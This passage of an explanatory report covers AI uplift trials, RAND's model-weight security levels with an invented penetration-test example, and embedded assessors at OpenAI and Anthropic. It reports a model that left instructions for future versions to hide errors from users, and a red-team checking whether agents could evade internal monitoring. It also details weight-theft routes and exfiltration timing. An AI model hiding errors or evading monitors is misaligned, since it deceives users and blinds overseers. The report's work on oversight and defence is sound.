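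With so few participants, a ratio of 2.53 is hard to distinguish from the threshold of 2.8. The Opus 4 group needed an average score of 70% to reach the threshold. In a group of nine, one person scoring 63 points higher would have been enough. The ratio would also have passed 2.8 if the control group had scored 22% instead of 25%, even with no change in the Opus 4 group's scores.

Anthropic released Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard and Sonnet 4 under the less demanding ASL-2, according to its summary of the models. ASL-3 protections are for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (Ho and Berg, 2025) quotes Anthropic calling the decision to use ASL-3 "precautionary and provisional".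 Anthropic later explained that it could no longer confidently rule out that its most advanced model would help such people.

The planning trial was one of several tests behind the decision. Expert red-teamers saw substantially higher risk from Opus 4 in some parts of acquiring a weapon. But according to The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code*, Anthropic also found that both models made "critical errors that would have prevented real-world success for many actors".

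This evidence justifies caution, but it doesn't show that Opus 4 makes someone 2.5 times as likely to build a weapon, because a plan that scores 63% may still fail completely. Participants also used a version of Claude that ordinary customers can't get. Anthropic's report on its ASL-3 protections includes preliminary results from another uplift trial, which used a recently discovered jailbreak. Such a trial better reflects what an attacker with the public product could achieve.

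### Novices solving biology problems on a computer

Scale AI and SecureBio found much larger gains in a study published in February 2026. Participants used several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, sometimes with AI and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, typically completed one long computer task each, with or without AI.

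Zhang reports a 4.16-fold gain in accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests for which experts' scores were available. The experts could use the internet but not AI, and had 15 to 30 minutes per question. If the novices took longer, some of their lead may have come from the extra time.

The small number of participants limits what the study can show about novices in general. The written results come from the same ten people answering many questions, and asking them more questions wouldn't show how other people would do. Some participants also had experience in testing or prompting AI models, so they may have got more from AI than a typical novice would.

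Other problems probably made the measured uplift too small. For one difficult virology task, the researchers gave every participant the published paper describing the central method, so the control group didn't have to find it, a step AI might have helped with. A few participants also found questions from two public tests posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on one of the tests early.

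Safeguards hindered participants much less than they had hindered some of RAND's teams. About 90% reported little difficulty getting sensitive biological information from the models.

### The Active Site laboratory trial

Few researchers have tested whether AI helps people do practical laboratory work. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) describes an evaluation that began at Los Alamos National Laboratory in July 2024, in which people asked GPT-4o for help with standard tasks such as keeping cells alive. Hong and colleagues write that the few earlier public studies of laboratory work were short or had no more than about ten participants.

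Active Site's trial had 153 participants. The Packard Foundation, the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio helped pay for it. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three, as did five of the 76 with only the internet.

| Outcome | Internet only | With AI | Ratio | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
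| Growing cells, all participants | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 | *P* = 0.059 |
| Growing cells, participants who met the attendance rule | 62.5% | 79.7% | 1.28 | *P* = 0.025 |
| Later estimate for the core tasks together | – | – | 1.32 | 95% interval 0.69 to 2.35 |
| Later estimate for a typical task | – | – | 1.42 | 95% interval 0.74 to 2.62 |

The result in the first row is too uncertain to show whether AI helped or hindered novices. Only nine people finished the core tasks, and the AI group would have had the higher success rate if two more of its members had finished. The interval includes both AI cutting the success rate to a quarter and AI raising it more than two and a half times.

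The result for growing cells is stronger evidence that AI helps, but it is still uncertain. It is statistically significant at the usual 5% level only among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions or finished every task early. Leaving out the others weakens the protection against bias that random assignment gives. Correcting for the trial's four secondary outcomes would also lower the cut-off to about 1.3%, which the result would miss.

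The last two rows come from a Bayesian analysis, which combines the data with starting assumptions to estimate how probable different effects are. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, allowing for differences in task difficulty and participants' skill. They estimate an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all with a typical task of this kind. They hadn't planned this analysis and turned to it because so few people finished the tasks, so it deserves less weight than the planned one.

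The same analysis puts the uplift for the three core tasks together at only 1.32. Multiplying together an uplift of 1.42 for each task would overstate it, giving almost three.

The trial's data make a very large effect unlikely, but they are compatible with either no uplift or an increase of 30% or 40%.

Participants with AI usually got further even when they didn't finish. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. These 21 results aren't independent, because participants had to complete the early steps of a task to reach the later ones. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner and in fewer attempts.

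AI helped least where the models made technical mistakes. The models could give good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA. Participants with AI requested their first materials sooner than those without it, but they were about as likely to request the wrong ones.

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows people how to move their hands and what healthy cells look like. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI lost some confidence in it, while those without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

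Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. They greatly underestimated how hard the work would be for novices, and so overestimated how much difference AI would make.

### How much AI speeds up programmers

Uplift studies can also measure productivity. METR studies programmers because faster programming could speed up AI research. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports METR's first trial, in which 16 programmers completed 246 tasks on large software projects they knew well. The programmers chose their own tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one.

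The programmers expected AI to save them 24% of their time. They took 19% longer with it, but afterwards still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts' predictions were even less accurate, with economists expecting a saving of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%. AI developers should therefore be wary of users' own estimates of how much a model helps them.

The programmers had an average of five years' experience on their projects, so they often had knowledge that the AI lacked. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent time checking and correcting its output. METR warned against applying the result to people working on small new projects or unfamiliar code, who might well save time.

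METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports these changes in the time that tasks took:

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning programmers, late 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New programmers, late 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

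METR considers the new figures unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One participant completed none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

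Holding back tasks can hide much of the benefit. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI, and that AI halves the time for five of them but doesn't help with the rest. AI would reduce the total from 100 hours to 75, a saving of 25%. If the programmer holds back three of the tasks that AI helps with, the remaining seven take 70 hours without AI and 60 with it, so the measured saving falls to 14%.

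It was also difficult to record how long each task took, because some programmers worked on something else while an AI agent was busy. METR thinks AI probably helped programmers more in early 2026 than it had a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimated a speedup of 20% using assumptions deliberately chosen to favour a high figure.

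METR is considering running shorter trials with higher pay or giving everyone a fixed set of tasks. It could also assign each programmer to use AI for all of their tasks or none of them. That would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part.

Biological trials could run into the same problem. Active Site excluded anyone who refused random assignment, and students who depend on AI for their coursework may be reluctant to risk eight weeks without it. A trial could still compare its two groups fairly, because people would refuse before being assigned to a group. But its participants would increasingly be people who didn't expect AI to help them much.

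### Do written tests exaggerate the danger?

Active Site's results support the view that tests on paper or a computer make AI look more dangerous than it is. In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, AI made novices about four times as accurate on computer tasks, while in Active Site's study it made them perhaps 1.4 times as successful in the laboratory. Newer models can't explain most of this gap, because participants in both studies used many of the same models. The two ratios aren't directly comparable, though, because the studies had different participants and used different measures.

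One possible explanation, from Hong and colleagues, is that experts write the questions in most biology tests, so the questions use the correct technical terms and include the relevant details. A novice with a failed experiment may not know which details matter.

The opposing view is that laboratory trials are too slow to measure the danger from current models. Active Site's participants had Claude Opus 4.1, the last new model they received, for only the final five days of the trial. Hong and colleagues point out that newer systems built for biology make fewer errors in analysing DNA sequences, and caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate. METR's returning programmers also went from being slower with AI to apparently being faster in less than a year, though all the problems described above apply to that finding.

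The disagreement depends largely on why novices fail. If they contaminate their samples or can't recognise unhealthy cells, a model that gives better written answers may not help much. If they fail because the model recommends the wrong DNA, a better model could quickly fix that. Active Site found signs of both problems, so a newer model might greatly improve novices' results at assembling DNA but make little difference on other tasks.

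Researchers could test this by repeating the DNA task with one group using a current model and another using a mid-2025 model. If the first group did much better, the older result would be out of date. Until someone runs this comparison, the trial is good evidence that models' high scores on written tests didn't translate into a comparable advantage for novices in the laboratory in 2025, but much weaker evidence that a model released in late 2026 is safe.

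Nobody has established how much uplift would be too much. The upper limit of Active Site's estimate, 2.62, is just below the 2.8 that Anthropic used as its threshold, but a developer couldn't use this to show that a model is acceptable, because Active Site measured success at laboratory tasks and Anthropic's threshold applied to scores for written plans. A threshold for laboratory work would need to account for how many people might attempt an attack, how many would succeed without AI, and how much harm each success could cause.

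## Assessing the security of model weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the classifiers, account bans and monitors on the developer's service. The stolen model will still refuse some requests, but the thief can train those refusals away, as OpenAI's researchers did with gpt-oss. As with an open-weight model, the developer can't recall or repair the copy, or see who is using it.

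Stealing a model is also much cheaper than training one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and puts the cost of running a stolen model at under half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief also needs the model's architecture (the structure the weights fit into), but may be able to work it out from the weights. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

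### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND's researchers wrote the report with Dan Lahav, now chief executive of Irregular. They interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior people at AI companies and six government security specialists. They then sorted attacks into five classes by the attackers' resources and defined a security level for each class. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND follow-up by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), reprints the definitions of the attackers.

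| Level | Attacker it should withstand | Attacker's resources | One protection at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited skills, several days, $1,000 | Staff need more than a password to log in |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | The weights stay on servers and never go on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, $1 million; or an employee with access | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
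| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Hardware limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | The top priorities of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Except for production use, the weights are on a network with no outside connection |

Each level includes all the protections of the levels below it. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. RAND defines SL5 more cautiously than the other levels, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations. In 2024, RAND said nobody could yet achieve SL5.

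RAND also lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories. Four categories cover running unauthorised code, stealing logins, defeating access controls, and bypassing them, for example by finding a forgotten copy of the weights. A fifth covers attacks specific to AI, such as training another model to imitate the original's answers. The other four are spying on networks and equipment, entering buildings, compromising suppliers, and recruiting or threatening people. Most of these methods have worked against real organisations, though not necessarily against AI companies.

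A developer with excellent security in one category can still lose its weights through another. Good encryption, for example, won't help much if an engineer with access takes a bribe. A high average score across the nine categories in an assessor's report would therefore mean very little.

RAND calls its lists of protections benchmarks and says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so developers cannot earn an official SL3 certificate. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but differed widely about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 protections would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Two competent assessors could therefore disagree about whether the same data centre meets SL4.

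### Work since 2024

Most of the newer work concerns SL5. In May 2025 a conference talk, *Security* (2025), described a group of about 40 people from across the industry who wanted American developers to have the option of SL5 within three years. The group, the SL5 Task Force, later grew to more than 50 participants, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report, goes further in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* and proposes a national effort to reach SL5.

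In March 2026 the task force published a first draft of its standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The standard is meant to make developers able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The draft concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and specialised chips. It would mainly be used by a developer that is close to fully automating its AI research and whose models another state would badly want.

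The design has two layers. The developer builds models on a network that can link several sites through encrypted lines but has no connection to the outside world. This network contains "weight enclaves", small isolated areas that hold the weights and run only code that the developer has tested and signed. Each enclave must be in a single building. Hardware limits how much data can leave the enclave, and staff must move anything larger on encrypted physical media.

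These rules could make it impractical to train one model across several data centres. Thiergart and colleagues list this as an open question, along with whether a private company can vet its employees well enough without a government's help.

Existing chips are another obstacle. The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted except inside protected hardware, is important. Thiergart and colleagues report that commercial AI chips still fall short. The makers don't claim that their chips resist physical attacks, for example, and NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend partly on the host computer's main processor. Developers need to persuade chipmakers to change their designs years in advance.

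The people thanked in the draft include OpenAI's chief information security officer (CISO), Anthropic's deputy CISO and two members of Irregular's staff, though they don't necessarily endorse all of it. Their involvement should make the standard more practical. It also means that companies helped shape a standard they may have to meet or be paid to assess others against.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the five levels to algorithmic insights, which are techniques for building better models. Such improvements halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Insights are harder to protect than weights because an employee can give one away in a conversation at a conference. A good result on weight security therefore doesn't show that a developer can keep its research secret. However, a thief needs chips, data and engineers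 to use a stolen technique, whereas stolen weights are a finished model.

### Choosing the attacker and finding every copy

The first step in an assessment is to choose which attacker to defend against. RAND deliberately doesn't say which level any particular model needs, so the developer has to decide, ideally after reviewing its capability evaluation results. The choice largely determines the cost, because defending against a spy agency requires different buildings, hardware and staff than defending against a gang.

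Suppose Larkfield AI, the invented developer from earlier sections, hires Rook Security, also invented, to test this claim: "Ten experienced criminals with $1 million and six months could not copy the weights of Larkfield 2, and neither could any one employee." The part about employees matters because an employee is already inside the company and needs no budget.

Rook then lists every copy of the weights and everyone who can reach each one. Larkfield's managers believe they have two copies, both in production. Rook finds more:

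| Copy | Who can reach it | What Rook notices |
|---|---|---|
| Production, in two data centres | 12 engineers | All 12 use restricted software and cannot read the weights directly |
| Research | 85 researchers | A debugging tool lets every one of them read all the weights |
| Saved versions from training | 30 engineers | 11 of the 14 near-final versions have no owner |
| Backup | Six employees and four people at the storage supplier | Larkfield's own list left out the supplier's staff |
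| Compressed test copy | Unknown | It is on an ordinary office server |

Research copies are a common problem because much popular software for debugging and studying models gives users full access to the weights. At SL3, RAND suggests no more than 20 people should be able to make copies. Up to 50 could work with the weights directly in an isolated room, and up to 100 could run their own code on a system that limits its output. The experts disagreed about these numbers. Some said weights can't be secure unless developers cut access to the low tens of people, and others thought so large a cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

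Rook next compares Larkfield's policies with its records. The policy requires two people to approve any copying of the weights. The logs show that one engineer approved three of the last 20 copies alone, using an emergency override that nobody had reviewed. Rook also reads the code that handles the weights and interviews the people who run it, who often know about workarounds that the documents omit.

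### Testing the controls and attempting a theft

Some controls are easy to test directly. Rook can try to log in with a former employee's account, connect an unapproved device or get a code change through without a second reviewer. RAND's SL3 benchmark calls for two independent layers of security, each strong enough to protect the weights if the other fails completely, so the testers attack each layer separately. RAND counts it as a failure if they defeat either layer, even if the other holds.

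RAND wants the outside team at SL3 to have substantial funding, the system's design and code, employee credentials and any other access it requests. These advantages partly make up for the testers' lack of time. If Rook assigns four people for five weeks, it has 20 person-weeks. Ten criminals working for six months have about 260, and the state operation that SL4 should withstand has about 5,200. Having the design saves the testers months of reconnaissance that a real attacker would have to do.

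The last test is a simulated theft. Rook creates a file of random numbers as large as the weights, Larkfield stores it under the same protections, and the testers try to get it out. Using a decoy avoids risking the real weights and conflicting with RAND's SL4 benchmark, which bars third parties from ever having access to the weights. At that level, RAND also recommends automated attempts, in which software inside the protected area keeps trying to contact an outside address.

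Larkfield authorises the attempt in writing and lists the systems and buildings it covers. Only a few managers know the date, because the exercise also tests whether the security team notices. Testers who enter buildings carry a letter that a guard or police officer can check by telephone. They stop at once if:

- their next step could expose the real weights or customers' data
- they reach a system that belongs to another company
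- Larkfield's service to customers slows down or fails
- they find signs of a real intruder
- they can't contact the manager who has authority to end the test.

The employee credentials let Rook find out what a dishonest employee could take. Rook should not try to bribe or threaten real employees, so part of this risk remains untested. It can check whether staff know how to report suspicious behaviour and whether anyone follows up on their reports. RAND cites a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of stealing information, which found that in almost 40% of cases people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest.

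Suppliers need the same scrutiny as employees. The newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* mentions a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach the Mythos Preview model. The article doesn't mention anyone copying the weights, which would be much more serious than using the model. But the same weakness could be disastrous if a contractor had more access.

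At the data centre, Rook checks the doors, guards, visitor records and disposal of old drives. RAND's SL3 benchmark requires at least two locked entrances or staffed checkpoints between any public space and the machines, frequent sweeps for intruders, and routine searches for hidden devices. RAND's example of such a device is a $180 USB cable that can provide full remote control of a computer.

Rook delivers its report to a few named people, because a list of unfixed weaknesses would help a thief. Larkfield deletes the stray copies, removes the override and gives researchers a restricted tool. Rook then repeats the successful attacks and looks for ways around the fixes. A new data centre or a change of supplier should prompt another assessment, because the earlier one did not cover the changed system.

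### How long it takes to copy the weights

Weights are large files, which gives the defender an advantage that is rare in computer security. The time needed to copy them over a network is:

time in seconds = number of parameters × bytes per parameter × 8 ÷ speed in bits per second

A model with a trillion parameters (the individual learned numbers), stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit per second:

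8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours

At 10 megabits per second, the same theft takes 800,000 seconds, or about nine days. If the security team needs a day to detect and stop the transfer, the thief gets all of the weights at the faster speed but only about 11% of them at the slower one.

RAND recommends much tighter limits. It suggests that a system on which authorised staff can run any code should output less than 1% of the weights' size per year. For SL4, it suggests a hardware limit on all data leaving the protected area, for example 5% of the weights' size per year. For a 1-terabyte model, 5% a year is about 12.7 kilobits per second, slower than an old dial-up modem.

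However, a thief may not need the whole file. A copy with only 4 bits per parameter, which here halves the size, can still perform well, so RAND advises developers to assume that an attacker will take only that much. Many models also consist of parts that specialise in different inputs, and a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. RAND therefore recommends planning as if the useful size were at most a tenth of the real size.

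| Outbound limit | Full copy (1,000 GB) | 4-bit copy (500 GB) | Tenfold smaller (100 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours | 13 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 4.6 days | 22 hours |
| 5% of the weights per year | 20 years | 10 years | 2 years |
| 1% of the weights per year | 100 years | 50 years | 10 years |

Even after a tenfold reduction, the two strict limits leave a long time to catch the thief, and the stolen model may be obsolete by the time the theft is complete. A limit of 10 megabits per second seemed adequate when the theft took nine days, but the security team now has to respond within hours.

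Strict output limits also restrict honest users. At about six bytes per word, 50 gigabytes a year allows about 23,000 answers of 1,000 words each per day, which would suit an internal research model but not a popular chatbot. RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some called them extremely useful, while others said they don't work and would badly damage legitimate use.

Compression can help the defender because text compresses more easily than weights. Compressing answers tenfold before they leave would raise the daily total to about 230,000 without loosening the limit. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) suggests a more radical approach: the most capable model sends only a few bits to a weaker model outside the protected area, and the weaker model writes the full answer.

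*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) studies weight theft from the attacker's side and considers ways to make weights harder to compress. Defenders can also check the traffic's content, not only its volume. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends requiring every message leaving the server to match an incoming request, which would block transfers that the server starts by itself.

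An assessor should check what the limit applies to. If it applies separately to each of ten sites, an attacker who controls all ten can take a different tenth of the weights from each and finish ten times sooner. RAND also suggests that approved researchers could each have a monthly quota of 1 gigabyte, with perhaps 50 accounts in total. Someone who took over all 50 could remove 50 gigabytes a month, enough to take the 100-gigabyte version in two months. The quota is far looser than a limit of 1% a year, so a developer that adopts it also needs a lower limit on the total.

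The estimate also fails if the thief doesn't use the network. Someone can carry a terabyte drive out of the building in a pocket within minutes, which is why RAND's higher levels include device bans and guards. A network limit also can't stop a thief from copying a forgotten backup in another building. Nor can it stop someone from training an imitation on the model's ordinary answers, which requires much less data than the full weights.

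### Certificates, penetration tests and full assessments

A developer may answer questions about weight security by pointing to a certificate such as SOC 2, which METR holds, or ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Both show that a company takes security seriously enough to let outsiders check its procedures. But the company helps decide which systems each certificate covers, and neither shows whether a particular attacker could steal a model.

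| | General certificate | Penetration test | Assessment against a named attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the company have sensible controls, and does it follow them? | Can testers break into these systems in the time allowed? | Could this attacker copy the weights by any route? |
| Usual seller | Accounting firms for SOC 2, accredited certification bodies for ISO 27001 | Ordinary security companies | Specialists with experience of that class of attacker |
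| Evidence | Policies, records and samples | Successful and failed attacks | An inventory of copies, design review, control tests and a simulated theft |
| Main gap | It may not cover the systems that hold the weights | It often leaves out insiders, suppliers and buildings | It is expensive and can't fully reproduce a state's attack |

RAND uses all three kinds of evidence. Its SL2 benchmark requires an accredited outside organisation to review and attack the system. SL3 adds the measures in NIST SP 800-171, the US rules for contractors who hold sensitive government information, and SL4 adds the controls of FedRAMP High, a demanding federal programme for cloud services. Each level also has many other requirements. RAND notes that government agencies, Google and Microsoft have suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security.

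A buyer who wants an assessment against a particular type of attacker should ask who will carry it out. At SL3, the assessors should be able to find and exploit new software flaws and know how state-sponsored groups work. At SL4, they also need a record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence services. An ordinary security company may employ such people, but it won't necessarily assign any of them to a standard penetration test.

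RAND has published the most useful material for planning an assessment, including real examples of nearly every kind of attack and a detailed list of protections for each security level. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* summarises that report and notes Lahav's role in it. Irregular has relevant expertise, but its published work on attacks by AI models doesn't show how well it can attack a developer's defences, so a buyer should ask for evidence of that. A buyer could also reasonably ask about its 2026 containment failure. Ordinary security companies publish plenty about attacks they have investigated, but normally keep clients' test results private.

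### What developers promise and what outsiders have confirmed

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish a safety framework that links a model's capabilities to the protections it needs, including those against theft. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, under which it released Claude Opus 4, covers both weight security and misuse. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* cites Anthropic as a company that limits outbound data, a control that could make a large theft slow enough to catch.

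In 2024 RAND observed that AI developers' safety frameworks often specified which attackers a model should withstand but didn't include concrete plans for achieving this. A later study suggests that vagueness is still a problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 developers' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%.

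These scores cover risk management as a whole, so they don't show that Anthropic's weights are the safest. Stelling and colleagues also assessed the developers' written frameworks, and a company may do more or less in practice. But the weaknesses they found would matter to anyone checking weight security. Many of the promises include phrases such as "as appropriate", some have become weaker without a clear explanation, and seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero for involving internal auditors. A developer that adopted all the best practices in the group would have scored 54%.

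A developer's framework should let an outside reader see which attacker the developer intends to withstand, whether insiders count, and what happens if a model reaches a dangerous capability before the security is ready. If the developer promises only to "develop" protections later, an assessor has nothing to test yet.

These documents have begun to gain some legal force. Developers who sign the EU's code of practice must give the European AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a framework. It is unclear what would count as a violation, and vague wording will make one harder to prove. The fine is also small compared with the cost of building an SL4 data centre.

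No developer appears to have published an outside assessment showing which of RAND's security levels it meets. A newsletter's estimate, in *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3, which would mean they could stop criminal gangs but not determined states.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that audits should cover model theft as well as misuse and other dangers. They propose four levels of assurance, based on how much an auditor has checked for itself instead of accepting from the company. The first level is current best practice. They recommend that the leading developers soon move to the second, in which auditors see more private information and examine the whole company. The top two levels aren't yet feasible, and only at the fourth could an auditor rule out significant deception.

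An assurance level measures how confident an auditor is that a company has reached a given security level. An auditor could be very confident that a company has reached only SL2, or have weak evidence that it has reached SL4. A developer that advertises one level should therefore state the other too.

### The case for secrecy

Developers have better reasons for secrecy here than in most of the assessments described so far. A published plan of a data centre's defences could help attackers for years, while a published jailbreak may help them for only a few weeks, until the developer blocks it. Under RAND's SL4 benchmark, developers should treat details of their weight security as sensitive. At SL3, most employees shouldn't know where the honeypots are (decoys, such as a fake copy of the weights, that raise an alarm when someone accesses them).

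Contracts for this work are almost as hard to find as results. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually grant private access through individually negotiated agreements whose terms outsiders rarely see. The public can't tell how long an assessor had, or whether they were given employee credentials or just a questionnaire. Publishing these details would give a thief very little help.

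Secrecy also protects developers from embarrassment. A company with poor security can make the same argument for secrecy as one with excellent security, and outsiders cannot tell them apart. This matters more for AI than for most businesses because a stolen model may harm people with no connection to the company that lost it. RAND argues that a single security team's unusual view of the risks could have consequences far beyond its own organisation.

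Bad results are the hardest to disclose. If a developer announces that it can withstand amateurs but not criminal gangs, the announcement may attract gangs. The developer could delay publication until it has fixed the main problems, provided the assessor sets a deadline. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the board, senior executives and in some cases regulators, and a summary or redacted version to everyone else. A regulator that receives a bad result can at least ask the developer why the model is still in use.

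The public version could name the assessor, the kinds of attacker considered, the access the testers had and the result without revealing any security controls. Larkfield, for example, might publish this: "In June, four testers from Rook Security spent five weeks examining how we protect the weights of Larkfield 2 against criminal gangs and dishonest employees. They had our designs, our code and employee credentials. They used an employee's access to copy a decoy weights file. We changed our systems, and in September they repeated the attack and failed. They did not test our defences against states."

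## Placing assessors inside the developer

An embedded assessor works inside the developer for weeks or months, with access to some of its internal systems, records and staff. Anthropic and OpenAI began bringing in embedded assessors in the second half of 2026, on quite different terms.

### What an embedded assessor can see

A tester with an ordinary account can study only how the finished model responds, while an embedded assessor can also find out how the developer made the model and what the model does inside the company.

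Developers' training records, for example, include checkpoints, which are intermediate versions of a model, and transcripts of its attempts at training tasks. These can show when a bad habit appeared and whether the training rewarded it. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had begun during training to leave instructions for its future versions, advising them to hide errors from users. Someone testing the released model might catch it hiding an error but would be unlikely to learn how the habit started.

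Developers' own staff also use AI agents, sometimes before the public can. An agent working on the company's code could do damage before any pre-release test begins. Outsiders can't tell how much of this work the developer monitors without access to the monitoring system's settings and logs.

Developers also choose which incidents to announce. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 and described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A court may not agree with that description, but an assessor with the company's incident records could check whether the public has heard about the worst cases.

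Some of the most useful information isn't in any record. An engineer may know that a log is incomplete, or that a team dropped a test because it kept failing. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, says employees "help you find your blind spots."

### The summer pilot at OpenAI

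METR and Redwood Research tried this kind of access before either developer had publicly promised it. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, one researcher from each worked at OpenAI on its system for monitoring its own AI agents. They mainly wanted to know what share of the agents' activity OpenAI monitored, and whether agents could disable or get around the monitoring. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that the two had access to OpenAI's codebase, internal documents and the monitors' prompts and settings. They also interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers.

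OpenAI had the assessors accompanied on site and gave them its own devices, which never left the premises, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. These precautions are reasonable even with a trustworthy assessor, because attackers who break into its systems have much less to steal if it never takes the developer's files off site. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its public-facing systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive.

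OpenAI's researchers and security staff received a private 61-page report. The public got a broad summary on 22 October, more than ten weeks after the pilot ended. The pilot revealed several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes.

OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the assessors could not independently disclose the redactions. This was the worst of the terms, because readers can't ask about omissions they don't know about. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

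The summary also describes a system that has since changed. OpenAI was already expanding its monitoring during the pilot, and the researchers assessed only the version that existed on or before 21 July. An embedded assessor who stayed longer could have checked the new version and the fixes.

### Anthropic's two arrangements

Anthropic promised in September to give outside evaluators nearly the same access as an employee. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on 12 September that his company would do the same (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

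Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Faculty's planned tasks include evaluating models, attacking them and assessing whether they behave as intended. Anthropic said embedded evaluators would be able to observe training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide.

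METR got its access in October, and it seems to have overtaken Faculty. Its six researchers have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic said at that point that its other partnerships were at an early stage and that it was in early discussions with several more organisations, including Hugging Face.

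Faculty's other difficulty is that its parent company does business with Anthropic. The parent and Anthropic already run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Tom's Guide mentions this alongside an open letter from a group of evaluators, who argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess.

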